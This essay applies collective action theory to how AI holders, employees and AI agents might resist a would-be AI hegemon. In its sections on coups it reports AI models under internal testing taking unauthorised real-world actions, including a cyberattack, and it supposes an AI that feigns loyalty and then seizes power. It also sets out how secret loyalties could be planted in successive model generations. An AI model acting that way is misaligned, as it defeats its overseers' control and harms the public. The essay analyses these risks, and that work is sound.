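Rewards and penalties matter most when nobody has enough at stake to pay for resistance alone. That was true of the million equal AI holders with $1,000 each to lose, but real AI holders are very unequal. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, while most people use AI that runs in somebody else's data centre. A very large group can still include a few members who would gain from stopping a would-be hegemon even if they paid the whole cost themselves.

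*A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) repeats a true story from the political scientist Russell Hardin about an industrialist who was willing to give $27,000 in campaign contributions for a tax change worth $15 million to him and $150 million to other people. He didn't need to organise the others, because the contributions were worth making even if they all free rode.

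### How few could pay?

A *sufficient subgroup* is a set of members who would gain by providing the collective good themselves even if nobody else contributed. The economist Thomas Schelling called the smallest number of people who can gain by cooperating when everyone else does not *k*. Hardin applied this idea to Olson's theory in *Collective Action* (1982) and argued that a group's prospects for collective action depend more on *k* than on its total size. In a privileged group, *k* is 1.

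When stakes differ, it also matters which members take part. Suppose a would-be hegemon threatens AI holders with losses of $1 billion, divided as follows.

| Holders | Share of the total stake | Stake of each | Combined stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest | 8% | $80 million | $80 million |
| Five medium-sized | 4% each | $40 million | $200 million |
| A million small | 72% between them | $720 | $720 million |

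If a defence costs $10 million, the largest holder can pay for it alone and come out $70 million ahead. Each of the other five large holders could also pay alone and gain $30 million, so all six have some reason to wait for another to pay. The largest will probably pay, because it loses twice as much as any of the other five if nobody acts, and they know this. The million small holders pay nothing and get 72% of the benefit. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

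A $200 million defence is too expensive for any one holder, but the largest holder and four of the other five have $240 million at stake between them, enough to make a joint defence worthwhile. The largest and three others have exactly $200 million at stake and would only break even, as would the other five without the largest. The deal therefore needs the largest holder and at least four of the others.

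If the members of this subgroup split the cost in proportion to their stakes, the largest pays about $67 million and gains $13 million. The other four pay $33 million each and gain about $7 million each. The fifth smaller holder, which is left out, pays nothing and gains the full $40 million, so each of the five smaller holders would like to be the one left out. The first to walk away convincingly can stay out, because the other four then know that the deal will collapse if anyone else leaves, but if two walk away at once, there is no defence.

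As a rough gauge of the danger, suppose the largest company always joins, the other five decide at the same moment without talking, and nobody pays unless at least four of those five join. If each of the five is just as well off joining as staying out, each joins about 48% of the time, and the defence goes ahead only about one time in six. Six companies can talk to each other more easily than a million holders can, but having only a few large holders doesn't guarantee a deal, even when all of them would gain from it.

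If the defence costs $300 million, the six large holders can't fund it alone, because they have only $280 million at stake between them. The group as a whole would still gain more than three times the cost. But the six would need over $20 million from the small holders, or about $20 from each of a million people, which brings back the free-rider problem.

### When is it easy to go first?

The discussion so far has assumed that each defence either happens or doesn't. Oliver and colleagues found that when a good's chance of success rises gradually with contributions, a great deal depends on how far the next contribution raises it. Someone with a stake of *V* will pay a further cost *c* only if it raises the chance of success by more than *c*/*V*. For example, a person with $20,000 at stake should pay $100 only if it adds more than half a percentage point.

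They illustrate this with potholes. In a middle-class district, the first call to city hall might give a 40% chance of a repair, the second might raise it to 70% and the sixth to 90%. Returns diminish, so the first call is easily worth making but the seventh hardly is. In a poor district with little political influence, the first twenty calls might bring the chance to 1%, the next twenty to 10% and the next twenty to 90%. Returns rise here, so nobody wants to make the first call, which achieves almost nothing on its own.

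The main example is a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes where a school closure would cost the owners $20,000 each on average, and spending $100,000 on a lawyer would certainly prevent it. If returns diminish steeply, the first $10,000 might bring a 90% chance of saving the school, and the next $10,000 only another two percentage points. An owner with more than $11,111 at stake would then gain by paying the first $10,000 without help from the others, but only an owner with more than $500,000 at stake would pay the next $10,000. Somebody will therefore probably hire the lawyer, but nobody will spend much more than the first $10,000.

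In such cases the keenest people tend to contribute first, which is wasteful because only they would have been willing to make the later, less productive contributions. In computer simulations by Oliver and colleagues, groups in which the keenest went first gave as much as 20–30% less than groups in which they went last. A donor who promises to match other people's gifts avoids this problem by getting the others to give first.

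When returns rise, so that each contribution adds more to the chance of success than the one before, the first contribution is the hardest to get. An owner called Jones has $30,000 at stake and $10,000 to give, but the first $10,000 raises the chance of success by only 1.56 percentage points, which is worth $468 to him. He would need about $641,000 at stake to break even by going first. If the owners agree to raise the full $100,000 together, with refunds for everyone if anybody drops out, his $10,000 helps make success certain and he gains a net $20,000.

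Without an agreement like that, the group needs a *critical mass*, a few members with enough interest and money to bear the early losses. Once they have contributed, each further contribution achieves more, and others join in. Oliver and Marwell point out in *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* that when returns diminish, the early contributors instead provide the good themselves, so everyone else can free ride.

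None of this work is about AI, but resistance to a would-be hegemon could include both goods with diminishing returns and goods with rising returns. Audits of a suspect AI system probably have diminishing returns, so a single worried customer might pay for the first few. An independent alternative to the would-be hegemon's AI has rising returns, at least at first, because a half-built data centre provides no protection.

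Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, proposes a research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier of AI. He estimates the full cost of training a new frontier model at billions of dollars. If a thousand universities gave $100,000 each, they would raise only $100 million, so a university has little reason to be the first to give. Governments, philanthropists or large companies would have to contribute enough to make the commons viable. Konwinski concedes that even then the commons would have a smaller budget than the largest private labs.

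An organiser looking for a critical mass should probably start with those who have the most resources. In one of Oliver and Marwell's models with rising returns, once a campaign had passed the minimum needed to achieve anything, finding people with more resources helped it more than finding people with more interest. One cloud company with only mild interest might therefore contribute more to the resistance than a thousand enthusiasts with little computing power.

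### Who holds AI capacity in 2026?

Ownership of AI chips looks much more like the example with six large holders than the one with a million equal holders. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at the end of 2025, or roughly 25% of the world total. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. The combined share of Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

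The shares by country are just as lopsided. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. Governments own little of this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, found that companies' share of performance grew rapidly while the share of governments and universities shrank. But a government can sometimes order companies on its territory to act, so ownership figures understate how much computing power the American government could control.

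Owning chips is also different from using them. The table gives median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column is a rough calculation based on Google's 5 million being a quarter of the world total.

| AI developer | H100 equivalents used, December 2025 | Rough share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 8% |
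| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 3% |

The estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five developers used about 30% of the total, which fits Epoch AI's conclusion that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. A cloud company might therefore do serious damage to a would-be hegemon by refusing to rent it chips. Few other AI holders could do that much damage alone. The company would lose the rent, though, and a competitor might take over the contract right away.

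The largest holders could afford to resist. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the expected capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. At that rate, the four companies spend $200 million about every two and a half hours, enough to pay for the defence that needed five of the six large holders. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives a total of up to $828 billion for five companies. But investors expect a return on this money, and most of the benefit of a defence against a hegemon would go to other people.

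Small holders are in a better position with the models themselves, because they can download *open-weight* models and run them without the developer's permission. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long ago a publicly available closed model had first matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that the gap had averaged four months since January 2026. The real gap may be wider because, as Raschka notes, labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

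A three-month lag may matter little if a bid for control takes years, but somebody with a good model and one computer still can't do the work of a data centre. An open-weight model is also a collective good that one large developer can provide alone, because training it costs the same however many people download it. Small holders already depend on a few large ones for much of their independence, since they can keep the models they have downloaded but can't make a developer release the next one.

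### Why do allies leave the work to the largest?

Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser studied a similar imbalance among countries in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). Deterring an attacker protects every member of an alliance, so each member's military spending also benefits the others. Suppose the larger of two allies would buy 15 units of defence if it were alone and the smaller would buy 10. Once the larger has bought its 15, the smaller already has more than it would have bought for itself, so it buys none. The larger ally then pays for all the defence, even if it gets only 60% of the benefit.

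Real allies rarely leave all their defence to one member, but Olson and Zeckhauser found that NATO countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of their income on defence. In 1964 the United States spent about 9% and Luxembourg less than 2%. This difference is weak evidence of free riding, because the United States also had commitments outside NATO.

The pattern later weakened. Todd Sandler and John Forbes argued in 1980 that this was because NATO had come to rely less on the threat of nuclear retaliation and more on conventional forces. A nuclear threat can protect every ally at once, but a tank division guarding one border can't guard another, so countries had more reason to buy their own. Smaller AI companies may likewise leave the search for flaws in the would-be hegemon's software to the largest, but each has to pay for the security of its own network.

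States sometimes go further and leave resisting a rising power entirely to others, which scholars of international relations call buck-passing. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argued in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990) that states do this when they believe defenders have the advantage and so expect whoever is attacked first to hold out for a long time. In August 1939 the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany and left Britain and France to fight it. France fell the following June, six weeks after Germany attacked it, and a year later Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

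If this theory carries over to AI, large holders are most likely to wait when they think a would-be hegemon will need years to defeat its first rivals. Waiting would be disastrous if AI let the attacker win quickly. A holder who expected this would have more reason to help the rivals at once, so an accurate public estimate of how fast AI could shift the balance of power might make buck-passing less common.

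History does not assure us that a few powerful states will eventually balance against a hegemon. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth, Richard Little and colleagues examined eight international systems spanning more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. Ancient states differed from AI companies, but they had much stronger reasons to resist than most firms do, and they could see the military threat approaching.

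### Joining the hegemon, or becoming it

All these examples assume that the largest holder wants the would-be hegemon to fail, but that holder may prefer to join it. In the $200 million deal with four of the five holders, the largest gained only about $13 million by taking part. The would-be hegemon could block a defence worth $1 billion by offering that holder $14 million to stay out, because the others would have no profitable deal without it. The would-be hegemon might not even have to pay, since a promise to leave the largest holder's $80 million alone would remove that holder's reason to resist.

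Randall Schweller argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that some states join the stronger side because they hope to share the winnings, whereas theories of balancing tend to assume that states mainly want to keep what they have. Italy, for example, declared war on France in June 1940, when France was already close to defeat. An AI company might likewise sign on as a preferred supplier to one side once it expected that side to win.

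The largest holder might also make its own bid for control. Most companies with enough chips and money to stop a would-be hegemon could plausibly become one themselves, if their staff went along with it. Some kinds of resistance carry less of this risk than others. A company that pays for a lawsuit against its rival gains little power over anyone else, but one that builds an even larger data centre to keep up also strengthens its own position. Small holders then depend on the large ones to keep opposing each other, and a merger or private agreement could end that.

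Large and small holders have the most in common when the large ones can't buy their own safety privately. According to Oliver and colleagues, Hardin argued that collective action is more likely when the people with the most at stake have no private alternative. A company that fears only theft can improve its own security. If it fears that a would-be hegemon will seize its data centres, it needs working courts, which also protect small holders.

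The interests of large and small holders diverge when the large ones can choose a defence that benefits them more than it benefits others. They might back a licensing law that restrains the would-be hegemon but also bans open-weight models, which would leave small holders dependent on several companies instead of one. Konwinski gives a milder, real example. Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen its AI's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems, then reversed it after researchers objected. He accepts that many leaders of frontier labs are thoughtful and face hard problems, but objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

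A large holder has a strong reason to refuse a private deal with a would-be hegemon, because nobody can make the hegemon keep its promises once its control is secure. But the holder may not see this in time. In the third century BC, the Chinese state of Qin faced six major rivals, which could have combined against it. The easternmost, Qi, stayed out of the fighting while Qin conquered the other five. According to the traditional histories, Qi's chief minister was taking Qin's money. Qin annexed Qi in 221 BC.

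## Does the would-be hegemon have a collective action problem of its own?

A single actor that funds its own bid and keeps what it wins has no free riders, but no ruler has ever been that self-sufficient. Rulers need people to carry guns, collect taxes, maintain machines and lend money, and they must pay these people, watch them and keep them from changing sides.

In March 1920, a naval brigade that the German government had ordered to disband seized Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Army leaders refused to send troops against the rebels, and the elected ministers fled. But senior officials would not take Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike cut off the city's trains, electricity and water. He gave up after four days.

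A leader's task is easier than the resistance's in one respect, because a leader can pay those who help and give nothing to those who don't. But helpers can demand more money, sell their services to a rival or expose the plan.

### The price of loyalty

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues studied how much leaders must spend to keep their supporters loyal. In their *selectorate theory*, the selectorate is everyone with some say in who leads, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

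In a simple version, a leader has revenue *R*, a selectorate of *S* people and a coalition of *W*. A supporter who helps a challenger win has a *W*/*S* chance of a place in the new coalition, where an equal share of the revenue would be *R*/*W*. Changing sides is therefore worth *R*/*S* on average. The leader has to pay each supporter slightly more than *R*/*S*, and keeps roughly *R*(1 − *W*/*S*).

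Suppose revenue is $1 billion, the selectorate has 10,000 members and the coalition has 1,000. Each supporter costs about $100,000, so the leader keeps $900 million. If AI reduces the coalition to ten people, each still costs $100,000, but the coalition costs only $1 million in total.

This works only if the ten are easy to replace. If just 20 people have the necessary skills, changing sides is worth $50 million to each, and the ten together cost half the revenue. The theory isn't about AI, but it suggests that a would-be hegemon who depends on a few brilliant engineers would have to pay them very well until AI could do their work.

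The political scientist Jessica Weeks disputes the theory's claim that a ruler's inner circle loses power when the ruler does, since many of its members have their own sources of power. Similarly, an engineer whom every rival company wants to hire has little to fear if the boss loses power.

The size of the coalition also affects everyone outside it. Leaders who need many supporters tend to provide public goods, because paying so many people individually is expensive. A leader who needs only ten has less reason to provide anything that benefits the whole population.

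### Replacing the helpers

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could reduce the number of people a coup requires. They mean AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that openly obeys one person. The three researchers don't expect this to happen by default, since military AI would face close scrutiny. But a head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to ask for obedience, and a country that fears war may deploy new systems in a hurry. In one of their scenarios, developers train robot soldiers to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. The robots needn't replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions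 when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

*Secret loyalties* would let a leader use people who never agreed to help. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced its engineers with obedient AI. He orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to its successor. Eventually an army buys the descendants, and its generals unknowingly install his forces. Forethought judged in 2025 that this would be very hard to do unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work by human staff. Automating AI research would remove that obstacle. By July 2026 the leading companies believed they could be close to automating it, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than a thousand employees of those companies.

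Someone with exclusive access to the strongest AI could use it to replace expert advisers and weapons designers. Building a private army has always been slow and conspicuous because it takes so many people. With good enough AI and robots, a small group might design and manufacture weapons without hiring anybody who could blow the whistle. Access could become exclusive if rising costs drive other companies out, or if executives keep the newest models from their own staff.

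A hypothetical plot illustrates how much these changes could affect secrecy. It needs 450 soldiers and officials, 40 engineers and 10 advisers, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it.

| Helpers that AI has replaced | People still needed | Chance that the plot stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | Less than 1% |
| Soldiers and officials | 50 | 61% |
| Engineers as well | 10 | 90% |
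| Advisers as well | 0 | 100% |

The remaining helpers have a good reason to refuse, because a successful leader could later replace even close allies with AI, despite any promises. But a helper who refuses loses the pay, and refusing achieves nothing if somebody else takes the job.

### What happens to strikes?

Automation could weaken strikes long before it is complete. Suppose a government needs 700 of 1,000 jobs done to keep running, and any worker can do any job. A strike by 301 workers stops it. If AI takes over 500 of the jobs, the government needs only 200 of the 500 remaining workers. A strike still needs 301 workers to stop the government, but that is now about 60% of the workforce instead of 30%. Once AI does 700 jobs, even a strike by every remaining worker can't stop the government.

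However, workers are not really interchangeable. If AI ran everything except the repair of power stations, a few hundred technicians could shut the country down. By Olson's reasoning, they would also find it easier to organise than a million office workers. Automation might therefore concentrate the power to strike in a small group for a while before removing it.

People could also lose the leverage they have as taxpayers. Forethought compares AI with oil, which can make governments less accountable because they no longer depend on taxing their citizens. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would be less vulnerable to a tax strike and would lose less if its people became poor.

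### Can a leader trust AI helpers?

Replacing people with AI removes some possible traitors but may introduce others. Davidson and his co-authors warn that an AI system might pretend to be loyal, help stage a coup and then take power from the person who ordered it. A leader might also worry that someone else had secretly made the system loyal to them. Checking for this would take skilled engineers whom the leader trusted, so the leader would again need more human helpers.

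Recent events give leaders some reason to be cautious about relying on AI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that models under internal testing at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". But the danger will deter only leaders who recognise it, and an AI system that convincingly imitates loyalty could fool them. Everyone else would be no better off if the AI then betrayed the leader.

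Developers could also train AI to refuse. Forethought recommends training it to follow the law and to reject requests to insert secret loyalties. Such training could replace some of the protection that society now gets from soldiers who won't obey illegal orders. It might even work better in one way, because a soldier has to guess whether the rest of the regiment will refuse too, while identical copies of a model will tend to respond alike to the same order. But a leader who finds a way around one copy's training could probably use it on all of them.

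Writing the rules is difficult because a coup may look legal at first, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves may disagree about what the law requires. Parts of a plot can also resemble ordinary lobbying or security work, so a model with access to only one conversation may not detect the plot. Company insiders, who are among the most likely plotters, can often use versions of the model with few restrictions. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want companies to keep and review records of how their staff use AI, and independent auditors to check the models for secret loyalties.

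Rivals with similar systems might also block a bid for power if they chose to oppose it. For this reason, the three researchers recommend sharing the strongest capabilities among several independent bodies, although they still see a serious risk when several companies are equally capable.

### The people who could walk out

Until AI can do their jobs, engineers and researchers can refuse to build what a would-be hegemon needs. Events in 2026 give some indirect evidence of what happens when they object. It is indirect because those who objected were mostly worried about humans losing control of AI, not about one person using it to take over.

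Researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic in February, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. In July, 1,171 people, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research.

On 9 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He left two months before his equity vested, according to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026). Marks and another senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, stayed at the company but publicly confirmed some of what he had said.

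In early October, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explained in *The Atlantic* why he had quit the company. He blamed its culture, and OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio appealed to others to follow. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), he acknowledged that staff have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that their safety work wasn't slowing the race enough. He invited them to join efforts such as LawZero, a non-profit he had founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. An offer like that makes leaving easier, though it isn't clear whether anybody left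 because of his appeal.

Antonin puts the views of Coxon's resignation announcement at more than 115 million. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public interest in AI risk, which grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. At the end of September, AI executives signed a non-binding safety pledge with President Trump, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian report on Robinson's resignation (2026).

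It is harder to tell whether the resignations changed what the companies did. OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, and Nolan attributes these steps partly to the growing concerns that led to the July statement. But OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have put pressure on both companies even if nobody had resigned.

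Luck and timing mattered too. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that the public wasn't receptive to earlier warnings, but that by September the Hugging Face attack and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had made people outside the industry far more ready to listen. An employee deciding whether to speak can't easily know if the public has reached that point.

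### Do employees free-ride on each other?

Like a whistleblower, an employee who resigns in protest bears the cost alone, and it can be large. Unvested equity is a selective incentive to stay. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so someone who left before their equity vested might give up a fortune.

In a passage that Bengio quotes, Coxon said that many of his former colleagues had accepted that the race would go on whatever they did, so they tried to make their own work as safe as possible. This is slightly different from free riding, because they seem to have doubted that anyone could solve the problem rather than hoped that others would. Either belief is enough to keep someone from quitting. Some may also be right that they do more good by staying.

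People who stay may even think that helping their company win is the responsible choice. Scott Alexander, a writer on AI, argued in the autumn against relying on a strategy called SURA, "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He wanted the more careful companies to be able to get ahead and use their lead to work on safety. Vitalik Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is much the same plan as openly seeking dominance, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". If Buterin is right, a would-be hegemon might recruit sincere people who would never have joined for the money.

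Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. Coxon's case supports the claim that it gets attention, but a company that can replace those who leave may carry on much as before.

Suppose a project has 40 engineers and can cope with losing five. If people leave one at a time, the first five give up their pay without stopping anything. They could instead sign a pledge to leave together once ten have signed, so that nobody resigns without effect. *Pacing the Frontier* also relied on many people signing, but its signatories risked much less than people who resign. One of them, John Schulman, said he signed because it helped establish "common knowledge" that AI companies might need to coordinate.

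Exposing a secret plot is different because one person with proof may be enough. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this kind of situation a *volunteer's dilemma* in 1985. Suppose exposure is worth $2 million to each insider, but anyone who speaks loses $1 million. Each would speak if nobody else were going to, but would rather leave it to a colleague. If identical insiders decide independently, and each expects to do equally well by speaking or staying silent, a plot known to two people stays secret 25% of the time. This rises to 46% with ten insiders and almost 50% with a hundred.

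In the earlier example, replacing helpers with AI made the plot safer because each person's 1% chance of talking didn't depend on the others. Here a smaller group makes exposure more likely, because each insider has fewer colleagues to rely on to speak up instead. A sole insider with these stakes would certainly speak. A would-be hegemon would therefore want insiders who had more to lose by talking or who believed in the plan.

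People may find it easier to speak out after someone else has. Benton, who had left two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more straight away. But passing on internal evidence is riskier than publishing an opinion. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Their dismissal doesn't make them whistleblowers, but anyone with proof of a plot would have to consider the same risk of being dismissed.

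Resignations could even help a would-be hegemon, because the people most likely to refuse an order would be gone. An engineer who suspects a plot may do more good by staying long enough to find proof, though the company might replace its engineers with AI first.

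## Can AI agents organise a large group for its members?

A would-be hegemon might use AI to replace soldiers and engineers, and its opponents might use it to replace organisers. If large groups fail to act because of organising costs, AI agents that do the organising for almost nothing could let a million holders combine as easily as six.

Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the most ambitious case that AI agents could organise a large group for its members. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap. In practice, *transaction costs* get in the way. These are the costs of finding the people affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal, so they include most of what Olson counted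 as organising costs.

Krier imagines that everyone has a personal agent that knows its owner's preferences in detail, for example that the owner will tolerate loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. If a factory proposed to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents would "solve the collective action problem instantly" by forming a coalition and naming a price for accepting the pollution.

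Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues write in *The Coasean Singularity?* that transaction costs consist largely of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them, and that AI agents could potentially do all of these very cheaply. An agent can also hold many negotiations at once and continue them for months, because it costs so little to run. But they don't assume that everyone will be better off, and they treat the overall effect as an empirical question.

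The British research agency ARIA is funding work on the missing tools. Its research plan, *Scaling Trust* (2026), proposes agents that can "mobilise, negotiate, and verify on our behalf", using cryptography and secure hardware to deal safely with strangers. ARIA expects its public testing ground for such agents to open in early 2027.

### Selling consent and buying protection

Krier's residents can sell their consent, because the factory is not allowed to pollute without it. Suppose the pollution would do £100 of harm to each of the 10,000 residents. Their agents can demand £1 million and divide it among the people who signed the agreement, so a resident has to join in order to be paid.

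Now suppose that the factory has a right to pollute, and the residents can stop the harm only by buying it a £400,000 filter. The filter is a bargain at £40 each, but as with the street lighting, a resident's own £40 buys them only 1p worth of cleaner air. The agents can find each other equally fast in both cases, but in the second, each agent serves an owner who would rather not pay.

Krier accepts that bargaining can't settle who starts with which rights, and leaves that to law and democratic politics. AI holders have bargaining power when a would-be hegemon needs their data, custom or labour, but not when it already has what it needs.

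Sellers can have trouble too, because the last resident to sign can hold out for a very high price. Krier suggests a bargaining club in which each person privately enters the lowest price they would accept. Software turns these prices into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same amount. He argues that people do best by being honest, since asking for too much risks losing the deal without raising their own payment. But if the price has to satisfy everybody, the resident with the highest demand sets it and can gain by exaggerating. Krier would make people who habitually ask too much pay a fee or a tax on the price they claim, but somebody must have the power to collect it.

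### What if people can refuse to join?

Olson returned to Coase's argument late in his career. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) point out that a truly voluntary agreement has two stages. Each person first makes a *participation decision*, choosing whether to join. Only those who join then bargain, and they may bargain perfectly.

Suppose a group of three is considering a project that costs 1.5 and is worth 1 to each member. Those who join will split the cost equally and go ahead if that leaves them better off. One member alone won't pay 1.5 for a gain of 1, but two will go ahead because each pays only 0.75.

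| Other members who join | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1 |

If the three members are alike and decide separately, then in one equilibrium each joins with probability one half. Joining and staying out are then both worth 0.25 on average, so nobody has a reason to change. The project needs at least two members to join, so it fails half the time, although it would be worth twice its cost.

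With six members and a cost of 2.5, at least three must join. Each joins about 19.5% of the time, and the project succeeds only about 9% of the time. The larger group does worse even though the cost per member is lower. Adding people while the cost stays at 1.5 doesn't help much either. With a million members, the project would be worth a million and cost 1.5, but fewer than one member joins on average, and the project goes ahead about 19% of the time.

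Bargaining and joining are already free in these groups, so an AI agent has no organising costs to remove. If joining instead cost a member 5% of the possible gain, the group of three would succeed about 30% of the time instead of 50%. In the group of six, a cost of 0.8% is enough to stop anyone joining in this kind of equilibrium. Agents that removed such costs would help, but they would only bring the success rates back to 50% for the group of three and 9% for the group of six.

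### Drawing lots

The members could do much better if they knew who was supposed to join. If two of the three expect to join and the third expects to stay out, neither of the two wants to leave because the project would then fail. The third is happy to benefit without contributing. Dixit and Olson found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, though even very small transaction costs eliminated the efficient one.

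AI agents could help here because they can all act on a shared signal, which is why Krier calls them "a built-in coordination device". Three agents could draw lots for the two places and tell their owners the result. As long as each owner expects the others to respect the draw, each does best to respect it too, and the project always goes ahead.

Drawing lots is more fragile in a large group. In the earlier example, a million holders each have $1,000 at stake and a defence costs $10 million. To enforce itself, a draw would have to pick 10,001 of them to pay $999.90 each. Each would gain only ten cents, and a holder might well refuse to risk $999.90 for that. If the draw picked 20,000, each would owe only $500, but any of them could drop out knowing that the remaining 19,999 would still find the defence worth buying.

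### Keeping outsiders out

Dixit and Olson's example uses a good that nobody can be stopped from enjoying, so voluntary bargaining might still work when a group can shut out people who don't pay. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) test this in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* with two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. The families should buy the good cable together and split the cost equally, which would leave each 8 better off.

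But suppose one family refuses to take part, and the other buys a cable alone. The buyer can cut the first family off, but would rather sell it access. If they split the value of access equally, the buyer ends up with 5 from the poor cable and 4 from the good one, so it buys the poor one. The family that refused pays 10 for access worth 20, so it gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by co-operating.

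A pool that protects AI holders against attacks could face the same problem. Once it has built its defences, it gains by selling them to latecomers, so holders have a reason to wait. But the result depends on how people negotiate. Using a different model of negotiation, Paltseva and Ellingsen found in *Confining the Coase Theorem* that two parties reach an efficient outcome even when taking part is voluntary, but that three or more sometimes can't.

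People seem a little more co-operative than this theory assumes. When experimenters ran Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory, making participation voluntary did less damage than predicted, particularly with more players. Letting the players talk first did little to help them agree on who should join. In Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm's *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2010), however, few players joined a coalition that required its members to do whatever was best for all the members together.

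### All or nothing

The three members could also agree that the project will go ahead only if all three join. Staying out would then be worth nothing and joining would be worth 0.5, so everyone would join. In one experiment, players provided significantly more of a collective good when a coalition could form only if everyone joined it.

But people may not carry out the threat. If two members have joined and the third refuses, the two still gain 0.25 each by going ahead, and the third can count on that. AI agents might be able to rule this out. ARIA lists "credible commitments" among the things agents could do better than people, meaning that an agent could verifiably bind itself to a future course of action. If three agents had provably given up the option of going ahead without the others, nobody would have a reason to refuse.

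Requiring every holder to sign could work well for a few large AI holders, such as the six in the earlier example, but it would be reckless for a million. If each agent had a one in 100,000 chance of being offline or badly configured, all million would sign only about once in 22,000 attempts. A would-be hegemon could also block the whole defence by winning over a single holder. The group could lower the requirement to 99%, but 10,000 holders could then stay out without blocking the agreement, and every holder would prefer to be one of them.

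### How large can a voluntary group get?

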